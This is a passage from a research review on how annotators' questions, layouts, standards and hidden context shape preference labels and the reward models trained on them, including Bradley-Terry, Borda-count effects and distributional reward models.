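Röttger and colleagues found that asking annotators about criteria instead of feelings made almost no difference to how much they agreed until they had detailed criteria to apply. Agreement was low both among annotators asked about their feelings and among those given only a short definition, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. Annotators given only the short definition seem to have fallen back on their own views.

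Judging whether something is hateful requires a cut-off, so the guidelines may have worked mainly by setting one. Guidelines for "better" would have to specify how to weigh accuracy against length and every other quality, which is harder to write down. High agreement shows only that annotators applied the same rule, and if that rule poorly reflects what users want, the labels will be consistently wrong.

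### Changing only the layout

Annotators' answers can change even when the questions and definitions don't. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023), in *Annotation Sensitivity*, had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, using five screen layouts. Each annotator labelled up to 50 tweets, and each tweet received labels from three people per layout.

When both labels were on one screen, annotators marked 26.8% of tweets as hate speech and 51.6% as offensive, the lowest rates for any layout. Annotators who judged all their tweets for hate speech first, then went through them again for offensive language, marked the most hate speech (33.5%). Those who worked in the opposite order marked the most offensive language (59.0%). Kern and colleagues suggest that tired annotators may have done worse on the second pass.

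Comparison classes could also have affected the labels. An annotator who sees an "offensive" box beside the "hate speech" box may reserve "hate speech" for tweets that are worse than merely offensive. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the one-screen layout also took fewer clicks.

The majority labels from different layouts often differed. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. With only three votes per tweet, two groups using the same layout would also have disagreed on many tweets. Kern and colleagues didn't collect a second set of labels for any layout, so it isn't clear how much of the disagreement the layout caused.

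They then trained BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the models trained on one-screen labels were the least accurate, at 77.2%, compared with 79.2% to 80.2% for the others. This measure gives equal weight to offensive and inoffensive tweets. Models did no better when their test labels came from the same layout as their training labels, so they don't seem to have learned anything specific to a layout.

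*Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) applies the same idea to AI annotators. Seven language models labeled these 3,000 tweets in 12 task designs, with the definitions held constant. In both studies, annotators give each tweet its own label instead of choosing between two, so a shift in standards alone could explain why some layouts produce more "offensive" labels.

### Questions still to compare

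Researchers use quite different labelling questions as if they were interchangeable. NVIDIA's annotators rate helpfulness and then say which response is better. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* picked the answer they would prefer to receive, with instructions to judge it overall and not to assume that a more personalised answer was better. No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned annotators to "better", "more helpful" and "prefer to receive" for the same responses. (The 15-person survey by Ghafouri and colleagues reworded the prompts they judged, not the question.)

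Comparing results across studies can't isolate the effect of changing the question, because the people and the responses they judged also differ. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues changed their baseline question between experiments, from "Which shows better behavior?" to "Which path do you prefer?", without testing whether the change affected people's answers.

The wording probably matters more for some annotators than for others. "Prefer to receive" refers to the annotator's own needs, while "more helpful" suggests the user's. These needs are the same when the annotator wrote the prompt, but an annotator judging a stranger's prompt may want something different from what the stranger wants. If this is right, switching between the wordings should change more labels for strangers' prompts than for annotators' own.

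The closest evidence on comparison classes is still Hsee's experiment with CD players. Knowing the usual range of sound distortion changed which player students valued more, but only when they saw one player at a time. If annotators behave the same way, adding "compared with typical chatbot answers" or "compared with an expert's answer" to the labelling question will change ratings of single answers more than choices between answers.

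An experiment on this should therefore collect both ratings and choices. If neither changes, annotators may have ignored the phrase, perhaps because they can't picture an expert's answer. If so, the researchers should show them a few examples.

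## What a reward model learns from mixed standards

If annotators use different comparison classes, the harm to the reward model depends on whether the classes change only the annotators' standards or also their weights, and on whether the model trains on ratings or choices.

### When the standard cancels

Suppose response A deserves 70 out of 100 and response B deserves 60. One annotator expects a good response to reach 55, and another expects 80. Each rates a response by how far it falls above or below their own standard.

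| Annotator | Standard | Rating of A | Rating of B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 55 | +15 | +5 | 10 |
| Strict | 80 | −10 | −20 | 10 |

If both annotators rate both responses, A still has the higher average. But if the strict annotator rates only A and the lenient one rates only B, B ranks higher in the pooled ratings, with +5 to A's −10. Comparing each annotator's own ratings restores the order, because both place A 10 points above B.

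A choice between A and B makes the same subtraction. Let u be a response's quality and s the annotator's standard. Then

(u(A) − s) − (u(B) − s) = u(A) − u(B)

A Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so the annotator's standard cancels as long as they hold both responses to it. Variation in the standard between annotators or prompts then does not affect training on choices.

An annotator's strictness doesn't affect which of two responses wins, as long as the annotator holds both to the same standard. This fails if they compare a short response with other short responses and a long one with essays. Strictness can also affect which pairs stay in the data. If developers discard pairs in which an annotator rejects both responses, they will discard more pairs from strict annotators than from lenient ones.

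### Comparing responses to different prompts

Annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, but Sun and colleagues see no theoretical need for this and argue that comparing across prompts can produce better labels. Two responses to the same prompt are often similar in quality, so annotators can easily pick the wrong one. Responses to different prompts differ more in quality on average. In one of Sun and colleagues' calculations, doubling the variance in quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 72.5%.

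In tests with six language models and two datasets, reward models trained on 40,000 cross-prompt comparisons were better at picking out good responses than those trained on the same number of same-prompt comparisons. The advantage was largest when responses to the same prompt were close in quality, and it shrank when their quality varied widely.

However, the preferences came from an existing reward model instead of human annotators, and it scored every response on a single scale. People might not do that. Suppose a recipe deserves 60 and an answer about tax deserves 75, but an annotator expects a good recipe to reach 40 and a good tax answer to reach 70. The recipe beats its standard by 20 points and the tax answer by 5. Because the two standards differ, they don't cancel in the comparison, and the annotator may call the recipe better.

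This would do little harm if annotators all shared one standard for recipes and another for tax answers. The reward model would learn scores relative to those standards, which would raise or lower the scores of all tax answers together without changing which scores highest. But if annotators' standards differ, their labels will conflict for reasons unrelated to quality, which could cancel out some of the benefit of comparing across prompts.

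### When the weights differ

A weight shift doesn't cancel even within a single prompt. In the earlier example with accuracy and clarity, one annotator's weights put A ahead and the other's put B ahead. The annotators disagree about the difference between the two responses' scores, so subtracting one score from the other can't remove the disagreement.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects annotators' choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. It can be the annotator's identity, the goal they were judging by, or even the day of the week. They also mention annotators who interpret the same instructions differently. An unstated comparison class would be hidden context too, since the reward model receives the prompt and the response but not what the annotator compared the response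 with.

If 60% of labels favour A over B, a Bradley-Terry model that fits this pair exactly gives A a lead of ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. The lead depends on how many labels favour A and not on how strongly the annotators feel. (In practice, reward models are often just as decisive on pairs that divide annotators as on pairs that don't.)

Training the language model can then magnify a small lead. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for the ideal result of RLHF, in which the probability of each response is multiplied by e^(βr). Here r is the response's reward, and β is larger when training puts more weight on reward relative to staying close to the original model. If annotators favor A over B by 60–40, β is 10, and the language model starts out equally likely to write either, it ends up writing A about 58 times as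 often as B, a split of about 98–2.

### Why the compromise wins

With three or more responses, the one that most annotators prefer doesn't always get the highest reward. Suppose the user with wine on the carpet could get any of these:

- A, a 400-word guide to stains and fabrics
- B, a short answer with a warning about wool
- C, the single sentence "Blot it with a cloth."

Suppose also that 60% of labels come from annotators who compare the responses to a professional cleaner's advice and rank them A, B, C. The other 40% come from annotators who compare them to instructions a friend might call out over a fresh spill, and who rank them B, C, A.

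| Response | Beats A | Beats B | Beats C | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B gets the highest reward even though 60% of labels prefer A to B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows the same pattern with five people ranking three colours.

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that, with hidden context, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by their average chance of beating the others. This matches an 18th-century voting rule called the Borda count. The reasoning goes like this:

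1. Training adjusts each response's score until no small change would reduce the total penalty.
2. At that point, the response's predicted chance of winning, averaged over its rivals, equals its actual average win rate.
3. A higher score always means a higher predicted chance of winning, so the response with the highest average win rate must have the highest score.

In the wine example, the fitted scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that B beats A 58% of the time, when the true rate is 40%, and that B beats C 82% of the time, when the true rate is 100%. The errors cancel in the averages, but all three pairwise predictions are wrong.

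Sun and colleagues' alternative to Bradley-Terry doesn't avoid this. They train a classifier to predict whether a response won, without giving it the rival response. In their simulations, the classifier worked better than Bradley-Terry only when about 10% or more of the labels were wrong. But a response's chance of winning against an unknown rival is its average win rate, so B would still come first.

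B may not be a bad choice. Nobody ranks it last, and Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring responses with broad support over ones that divide people. A developer should arguably want a decent compromise from a chatbot answering a stranger about a carpet, although the usual criticism of the Borda count is that it rewards blandness. But the developer didn't choose that compromise, and the same labels can produce a different winner if other details of the data change.

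### How the option set changes the winner

One such detail is how often annotators compare each pair. The 70% for B assumes that they compare all three pairs equally often. If they compared A with B more than twice as often as they compared either with C, A would get the highest reward. Without C, A would win by 60% to 40%. Including C therefore changes the winner even though C is nobody's favourite, which breaks Arrow's condition that a third item shouldn't affect the ranking of the other two.

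Near-copies have a similar effect. Suppose the language model writes three more versions of A that differ only in wording, so that annotators split evenly between them. The average win rate is then 54% for each version of A and 52% for B, so A ranks first again. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models produce many such paraphrases and describe a correction that gives less weight to responses with close neighbours, though someone still has to decide what counts as close.

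Developers can also change the winner by combining labels differently. If several annotators judge each pair and the developer keeps only the majority's choice, A beats both rivals and gets the highest reward. The 40% who pictured a fresh spill then have no influence.

The Borda result is also idealised, because it assumes unlimited labels and a reward model that can give each response any score. A real reward model has to score millions of responses with the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up weighted features of the response, can rank two responses the wrong way round even when every annotator agrees on which is better.

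### When the mix varies

The mix of standards also affects which response gets the highest reward. In the wine example, A does only if more than two thirds of labels rank it first. If a developer hires new annotators and the share who think of a professional cleaner rises from 60% to 70%, A's average win rate becomes 70% and B's 65%. A now gets the highest reward, even if no annotator has changed their mind.

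The mix can also vary by topic. Suppose specialists label the medical prompts and other annotators label the household ones. The reward model receives the prompt, so it can learn to score medical answers by the specialists' standards and household answers by the other annotators' standards. That may suit users, but it would be a side effect of how the developer assigned the work.

Annotators judged one part of Anthropic's public preference data for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on both parts, intending the objective to be hidden context. But the models could infer it from the prompt, and they scored ordinary requests for helpfulness and provocative ones for harmlessness. To hide the objective, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half the data using the opposite one.

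*Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) treats this overlap between prompts and objectives as a confounding problem. In its case study, the share of prompts whose type matches the user's objective can be set from 100%, as in the original data, to 50%, where the prompt reveals nothing about the objective. At 100%, the data contain no everyday questions from users who care mainly about harmlessness, so a reward model has to extrapolate to predict which answers those users would prefer.

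### Does disagreement average out?

Some disagreement between annotators is random and averages out with enough data. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a trained reward model ranks responses by their average value to annotators if the errors in individual judgments are independent and have the same distribution for every response, and if that distribution meets a mild condition on its shape. Random misjudgments of quality roughly meet these conditions.

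Weight shifts produce errors that are neither independent nor identically distributed. In the accuracy and clarity example, A's overall score is 0.4 + 0.5w and B's is 0.8 − 0.1w, where w is the weight on accuracy. When an annotator gives accuracy more weight, A's score rises and B's falls, so the errors aren't independent. A's score also changes five times as much as B's, so the errors have different distributions.

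The ranking can still be right when these conditions don't hold. If annotators' weights are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority will prefer whichever of A and B has the higher average score. But suppose 60% of annotators have w = 0.7 and 40% have w = 0.2. The first group prefers A by 0.02 and the second prefers B by 0.28. Assuming different people's scores are comparable, B is better by 0.10 on average, but 60% of labels favour A.

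Collecting more labels won't help, because it only makes the developer more confident that A should win. The margin of error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points with 100 labels and about 1 with 10,000.

Sometimes no amount of comparison data can show which response is better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example in which response A is worth 0 to everyone. In one population, response B is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the rest, so its average is 1. In another, B is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so its average is −1. Both populations split 50–50 between A and B, so a method that uses only their choices cannot distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under certain assumptions, collecting two comparisons per annotator instead of one can reveal the mix of preferences.

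### Predicting a range of scores

If hidden context can't be averaged away, a reward model might at least detect it. In distributional preference learning, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, the model gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. In one version, it outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ and predicts

P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

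where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 higher and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both are 3, it wins only 59% of the time. A second version of the method spreads the probability over ten evenly spaced scores.

The researchers trained both versions on the relabelled data and measured how much of the variation in scores came from the responses themselves rather than hidden context. For the first version, the responses accounted for 89% of the variation with only helpfulness labels, 77% with only harmlessness labels and 53% with both. The mixing of objectives was therefore detectable, even though the data didn't record which objective applied to each label.

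They then tested the models on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. The "cautious" models rank each response by the bottom 1% of its range instead of its mean.

| Reward model | Labels | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
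| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, cautious | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Ten scores | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Ten scores, cautious | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The distributional models did worse than the standard one until the researchers ranked responses cautiously. The test was also favourable, because helpfulness and harmlessness favour opposite responses to a jailbreak. Two comparison classes for "better" would usually conflict far less.

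The method did poorly on ordinary disagreement between annotators. Zhang and colleagues tested the version with a mean and spread on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Its AUROC for detecting pairs that divided annotators was 0.55 and 0.57, barely above chance, and it predicted annotators' choices only 53% and 57% of the time, compared with 66% and 68% for Bradley-Terry. Their own version, which also learns from ties and from the strength of preferences, did better on both measures.

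Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, let the distribution of scores take any shape, including one with several peaks. They compared the model's output with repeated human ratings of helpfulness. The output had several peaks for 38% of responses whose ratings were within a point of each other, 56% of those with ratings at least two points apart, and 63% of those with both low and high ratings. The model therefore detects some real disagreement, but it also often produces several peaks when people roughly agreed.

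Penalising responses with a wide range of scores helped much less here than with jailbreaks, improving the choice of the best response by less than 0.4 percentage points. Skipping the 30% of decisions with the lowest model confidence was more useful, raising accuracy on one benchmark by 5 to 7 points.

This model learned from ratings, so separate peaks may only mean that some annotators are lenient and others strict. The annotators with standards of 55 and 80 would produce two peaks for response A even though they agree that it is better than B.

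Learning the spread from choices has a different problem. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* that multiplying every mean and standard deviation by the same number leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. This wouldn't affect the ranking of responses, but if annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the multiplier could differ for each prompt. The choices alone therefore can't show which prompts divide people most.

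Their solution is to add two coarse labels per response, which record whether it clears a low bar and a high bar. Trained on HelpSteer3, a model with a mean and spread but no extra labels scored 78.7% on RewardBench, about the same as Bradley-Terry's 79.4%. Adding the labels raised this to as much as 83.8%, though the same model beat Bradley-Terry by only half a point on a second benchmark. Some of the gain may simply come from the extra information, since an existing reward model or an AI judge supplied the labels and the other models didn't get them.

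Fang and colleagues suggest that human annotators could supply these labels too. But the lenient and strict annotators would then give different labels to the same response, and their standards would no longer cancel out.

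## Ways to make annotators use the same standard

Distributional reward models deal with mixed standards after annotators have labelled the data. Developers can also try to prevent the mixing by changing the labelling question or its instructions. Which change helps depends on what divides the annotators. A fact sheet can help those who can't tell which response is correct, but if annotators know the facts and picture different users, the instructions need to say who the user is.

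### Rewriting one labelling question

In the wine-stain example, annotators choose between a two-sentence answer and a 400-word guide. A developer could make the bare question, "Which response is better?", more specific one clause at a time. (The wording is invented and untested.)

| Added wording | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "… for someone who has just spilled the wine?" | Annotators picture the same user | How much speed matters against completeness, and whether this is the real user |
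| "Put correct, safe advice first. If the responses are equal on that, choose the one that is quicker to follow." | The order of priorities | How large a difference in safety has to be before it counts |
| "If they are equally good, choose 'tie'. If you can't tell whether the advice is right, choose 'cannot judge'." | Forced guesses | How close two responses must be to tie |
| "Choose 'much better' only if the other response could make the stain worse." | The meaning of "much" | How likely the damage has to be |
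| "Use the attached cleaning notes to check facts, not as a model answer." | Differences in knowledge about carpets | Whether annotators can ignore the length and style of the notes |

Someone has to write the clauses about the user and the damage separately for each prompt, or at least each type of prompt. The other clauses would suit many prompts.

The rewritten question still asks annotators to choose between two responses, because a standard that an annotator applies to both cancels out. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) supports this. Five experts judged the same images by rating them and by comparing them in pairs. In at least 14 of the 15 combinations of image category and quality, they agreed more when comparing. The advantage was largest for overall quality and smallest for colour, so comparison seems to help most where the rating criteria are vaguest.

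### Telling the reward model who is asking

In the experiment by Malaviya and colleagues, describing the user to human annotators raised their agreement only slightly. The reward model needs the same description to learn from any labels that the description changes. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model that takes such a description as input.

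Their dataset consists of preference reversals. For each prompt, GPT-4 Turbo wrote two responses and two contexts, with each context favouring a different response. For example, one prompt asks for an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One response covers nutrition and the history of the topping, and the other covers sales. A context is either a short criterion, such as "considers the economic impact", or a scenario, such as a student preparing for a business studies competition. Each response is the right answer under one of the two contexts, so a model that ignores the context gets exactly half the answers right. In a blind check of 100 samples of each kind, people agreed with the intended answer 97% of the time for criteria and 95% for scenarios.

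Pitis and colleagues fine-tuned an existing 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 34,000 examples from their own dataset and UltraFeedback, a collection of AI-labelled preferences. The table shows how often each model picked the intended response.

| Test | Original model, no context | Original model, with context | Retrained model, with context | GPT-4 Turbo, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
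| Reversals, criteria | 51.0% | 86.7% | 98.5% | 90.1% |
| Reversals, scenarios | 51.0% | 74.9% | 96.2% | 74.8% |
| Multifaceted Bench | 51.6% | 67.9% | 78.7% | 64.0% |
| RewardBench | 81.8% | 83.3% | 87.1% | 82.1% |
| Chatbot Arena | 77.6% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 77.1% |

The reversal tests resemble the training data, so the high scores on them are unsurprising. Multifaceted Bench is better evidence because other researchers built it and the model hadn't trained on it. The original model handled explicit criteria much better than scenarios, whereas people did almost equally well with both. A description of the user may therefore be enough for annotators even when a reward model needs the criteria spelled out.

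Chatbot Arena is the most relevant test for ordinary labelling, since it contains real users' choices. Adding a context that GPT-4 inferred from each prompt and its two responses raised accuracy by less than 2 percentage points for either version of the reward model. With 1,000 test pairs, that could be chance. When GPT-4's input also included the user's choice, the retrained model's accuracy rose to 90.9%. This shows that a short description can capture most choices, but accuracy was this high partly because GPT-4 could describe the chosen response.

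Models can also ignore the context. Pitis and colleagues added an instruction saying that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get higher ratings. A model that followed this instruction would almost never agree with the Chatbot Arena users, but the original model agreed with them 65% of the time, the retrained one 52% and GPT-4 Turbo 39%. Developers who add context to a reward model should therefore test whether the scores change when the context does.

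Pitis and colleagues also show how an error can come from two places. Suppose the short wine-stain answer is really better by 2 points for a fresh spill. Told that the spill is fresh, the model puts the lead at 1.5 points. But it wrongly assumes an old stain, for which it thinks the long guide is better by 1 point. Its total error is 3 points, which can't exceed the sum of these parts:

error in judging the right context: |2 − 1.5| = 0.5

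effect of assuming the wrong context: |1.5 − (−1)| = 2.5

Improving a reward model's judgment of responses about fresh spills wouldn't help unless its input specifies that the spill is fresh. For this reason, Pitis and colleagues suggest that annotators' time might be better spent describing the context of an ambiguous prompt than ranking responses to it.

Developers may not have to write every description themselves. In another test, GPT-4 Turbo chose responses for five invented users. With no description of the user, the retrained model matched these choices 53% of the time. A profile that GPT-4 inferred from two of the user's choices raised this to 64%, and one inferred from 32 choices raised it to 76%, close to the 80% it reached with the true profile. Developers might use the same method to infer an annotator's default standard, though real annotators would be harder to profile because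 their choices vary from day to day.

### One quality at a time

An annotator who judges accuracy and clarity separately doesn't have to weigh one against the other. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers labelled the same responses for overall preference and separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They agreed on 61.65% of the overall labels, 69.00% of those for helpfulness and 66.53% of those for harmlessness. If chance agreement is 50%, kappa rises from about 0.23 for overall preference to 0.38 for helpfulness and 0.33 for harmlessness, which is still low. When researchers checked a tenth of the labels, they approved at least 90% of the separate ones and under 80% of the overall ones.

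The weighing still has to happen somewhere. The *Safe RLHF* researchers trained one model to score helpfulness (R) and another to score harm (C), then trained the language model to maximise

R − λC

The weight λ falls when the language model's responses meet a safety limit and rises when they don't. Annotators no longer set the weights, but the safety limit still depends on them, because the harm model learns the cut-off between safe and unsafe from their labels of individual responses. If their standards for "safe" differ, the differences won't cancel out as they do when an annotator chooses between two responses. Splitting the question therefore reduces the problem of shifting weights but makes shifting standards matter more.

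The resulting language model was considerably less harmful than one trained on overall preferences, but the training methods also differed. When the researchers kept the separate labels and fixed λ at seven different values from 0.01 to 100, none worked as well as an adjustable λ, so at least part of the benefit came from the method. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) reports a similar advantage for separate labels, but its comparison has the same confound.

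Asking about each dimension separately doesn't always make annotators agree, either. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared texts on several dimensions and overall. Their agreement was close to chance, with an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.070. Yet for six of the seven, overall preference tracked at least one dimension, with a kappa between 0.47 and 0.83, and the dimensions that best predicted overall preference varied by annotator. The researchers interpret this as a sign that annotators weighted the dimensions differently rather than making random errors. A halo effect could produce a similar pattern, if annotators decided which text they liked and then adjusted some of their other answers to match.

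The weights given to different qualities sometimes hardly matter. Annotators for *SpeechCritic* (2026) compared speech recordings on five qualities and overall. Giving the five equal weight predicted the overall choice in 93.0% of English–Japanese comparisons, and a more flexible model did no better. Equal weights predicted 82.6% of the choices for English–Spanish, where annotators agreed less. Perhaps one recording was usually better on most of the qualities, so any reasonable weights would pick the same winner.

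### Ranking the criteria

A fixed order of priorities determines in advance how much each criterion counts. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used four AI judges to assess legal answers on dimensions such as correctness and completeness, then combined the assessments in a fixed hierarchy. Replacing one judge's assessments with the others' left 91.7% of the 1,220 preferences unchanged and reversed 1.2%. The labels were stable partly because the same hierarchy was applied to every judge's assessments. This stability doesn't show that lawyers would choose the same hierarchy.

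A strict order of criteria can also give absurd results. Another example in NVIDIA's 2024 guidelines is a request for a list with lower-case letters as markers. If annotators applied the order rigidly, a list with false claims and correct markers would rank above an accurate list with capital letters, because instruction following comes before correctness. To reduce this problem, NVIDIA tells annotators to give the core instructions more weight, which leaves some of the weighing to them.

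NVIDIA also tied the strength of a preference to the criteria. It told annotators to choose "slightly better" only if the responses don't differ in correctness or instruction following, and "much better" if only one is correct. This sets part of the standard for "much better", but major differences in readability also justify that rating, and annotators have to decide what counts as major. Even with these definitions, agreement in the raw labels was only moderate.

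### Ties and degrees of preference

An annotator who has no preference but must choose will choose by something else, such as length or position. Wang and colleagues found that annotators slightly preferred Response 2 in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%. This could be a bias towards the response annotators read last. However, Response 2 also got higher helpfulness ratings more often, so stronger models may have written it more often.

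In *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization*, Sun, Chow and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to judge correctness first and to consider length, fluency, politeness and formatting only to break ties. Annotators could also answer "tie" or "both bad / cannot judge" instead of picking a response. Across 1,500 comparisons, they answered "tie" 36.5% of the time and "both bad / cannot judge" 8.3% of the time. In nearly half of the comparisons, a forced choice would have recorded a preference that the annotators didn't have.

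The human judgments matched those of an automatic scorer in 94.9% of cases, with a kappa of 0.92. This is weak evidence that annotators shared a standard, because only one person judged each pair and the annotators could see the tasks' known answers. The last option is also ambiguous because it combines "both bad", which is a judgment about quality, with "cannot judge", which is not. A labelling page should make these separate options.

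Developers often discard ties and slight preferences. According to Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, the Llama 3 team collected four levels of preference, merged the top two and dropped the rest. Liu and colleagues instead give each label a number z between 0 and 1, such as 1 for "better", 0.75 for "slightly better" and 0.5 for a tie. The training penalty becomes

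−z log sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − z) log sigmoid(r(B) − r(A))

With z = 1, this is the ordinary Bradley-Terry penalty, which keeps falling as A's score rises further above B's. With z = 0.75, the penalty is lowest when the model gives A a 75% chance of winning, which corresponds to a score gap of about 1.1. For a tie, the penalty is lowest when the scores are equal.

They tested this on two small models, using labels with different numbers of levels. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench.

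| Labels | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 2 (2B) |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact probability | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from adding a middle level, and the evidence for ties is weaker. When Liu and colleagues held the number of examples constant and varied the share of ties, accuracy on new pairs from the training dataset rose by one or two points at most. On RewardBench, Gemma improved from 83.2% to 84.9% when a quarter of the examples were ties and fell to 82.4% when three quarters were, while Llama showed no clear trend. Training only on ties failed, as expected, since a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same score.

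An existing reward model generated all these labels, and the researchers made the labels' average match that model's probabilities. Liu and colleagues compare this assumption to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Individual guesses were often far off, but the average missed by only one pound. Errors in human labels won't cancel out as well if something pushes most annotators in the same direction, as the rewording of the nuclear reactor prompt did.

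The best evidence from real annotators comes from Wang and colleagues, who got an improvement by multiplying the penalty by the strength of the preference. Another method, which required a larger gap between scores when the preference was stronger, brought no overall gain. The benefit of collecting preference strength therefore depends on how developers use it.

Liu and colleagues also propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer that response. This would give the label the same meaning for everyone. But annotators would then be predicting what others prefer instead of reporting what they prefer themselves, and the definition doesn't specify which population to consider. Nobody seems to have tried this with human annotators.

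### Reference answers and discussion

Reference answers help when annotators disagree because some know more than others. In Sun, Chow and colleagues' study, annotators saw a reference answer for every task. Each task had a definite answer, so they could mainly use the reference to check the responses.

For an open-ended prompt, a reference answer can become a comparison class. Suppose the cleaning notes are a 400-word guide from a professional. Annotators may start to see the guide as normal and the two-sentence answer as thin. They might also start to reward coverage of wool and dried stains because the guide covers them. That would be a weight shift, which could change their choices, while a higher standard for both responses would not. Annotators would then agree more because they would all prefer responses that resemble the reference.

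Researchers could test whether a reference answer affects annotators' preference for length by giving one group a short reference and another a long one with the same essential facts. If the second group chose the longer response more often, the reference would be changing that preference as well as correcting errors. A list of facts might be safer than a model answer. Fixed example responses, like the anchoring vignettes discussed earlier, also can't correct a shift in how annotators weigh different qualities.

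Annotators can also talk to each other. In *EditScore* (2025), which presents a reward model for image editing, two experts discussed each item. Complete agreement on one dimension, consistency, rose by 12.12% compared with independent labelling. A conversation can reveal that one annotator missed an error or imagined a different user, but it takes two people's time. It also makes agreement almost automatic, because the more confident person can persuade the other. Researchers would have to test annotators separately on new items afterwards to see whether discussion changes how they judge.

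### Written reasons and repeated items

NVIDIA's annotators wrote a reason for every preference, and the dataset includes 24,698 of these reasons. Wang and colleagues trained a model to write such a reason before naming the better response. It scored 88.1% on RewardBench, compared with 90.0% for a similar model that only named the better response. They suggest that a model can learn why one response is better more effectively on its own than from human explanations, but they caution that the dataset was small and the reasons had no fixed format.

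Writing a reason might still make annotators more careful. We can't tell from the NVIDIA data, because it has no group that skipped the reasons. The reasons are more useful for finding out what annotators had in mind. Wang and colleagues used a language model to classify them, and found that 61.4% discussed correctness or completeness, 30.3% coherence or clarity and 23.6% length. Nobody seems to have searched the reasons for comparison classes, although the dataset is public and phrases such as "for a beginner" would be easy to find. Mentioning a comparison class wouldn't prove that it influenced the choice, since people often justify decisions after making them.

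Repeated items don't bring annotators closer together either, but they show how consistent each annotator is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, annotators repeated only 68% of their choices after three days, so developers who use a single label per pair can't tell a firm preference from a passing one. Measuring every pair accurately would cost too much. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that a developer needs 28 to 97 labels per pair to estimate, within 10 percentage points, the probability that people prefer one response to the other. The number depends on how certain the developer wants to be and how evenly the pair divides people. Repeating a small random sample of pairs would be enough to compare two versions of a labelling question.

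To filter the data more cheaply, Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model, measured the gap between its scores for the two responses in each pair, and kept the pairs with the largest gaps. In three open models, the filtered data led to better reward models and better language models, as judged by GPT-4. As a check, they had GPT-4 compare 512 pairs 12 times each. Its verdicts matched the original label 83% of the time in the fifth of pairs with the largest gaps, but less than half the time in the fifth with the smallest.

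Like NVIDIA's filtering, this probably removes many pairs that involve a real trade-off, so the reward model learns less about the cases where annotators' standards matter most.

### Can agreement hide a worse measure?

By specifying the question, all these remedies replace the annotators' weights with the designer's. If the designer's weights don't match what users want, annotators agree more but their labels become less valid. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on "Which response is longer?", for example, but a developer would learn almost nothing about quality from their answers. Relatedly, Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should ask whether labels measure preferences at all before deciding how to combine them.

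*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that detailed criteria can miss what matters. Claude Opus 4.6 produced work at three intended levels of quality for each of 30 legal tasks, such as drafting a counterargument to a brief. Practising lawyers either scored the work against a detailed rubric that legal experts had written for the task, or chose the better of two pieces. The ranking from their choices had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, compared with only 0.150 for the ranking from rubric scores. Choosing also took less than half as long as scoring.

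The difference was smaller for individual judgments. The lawyers' choices matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and their rubric scores matched it 54.2% of the time. The result also depends on how Yang and colleagues varied quality, which they did by changing the prompts with advice from one experienced lawyer. The rubrics may have focused on points that all three versions covered. The lawyers scored one piece at a time with the rubric but compared two without it, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the criteria from that of the format, and it doesn't show that comparing two pieces with stated criteria is worse than comparing them without any.

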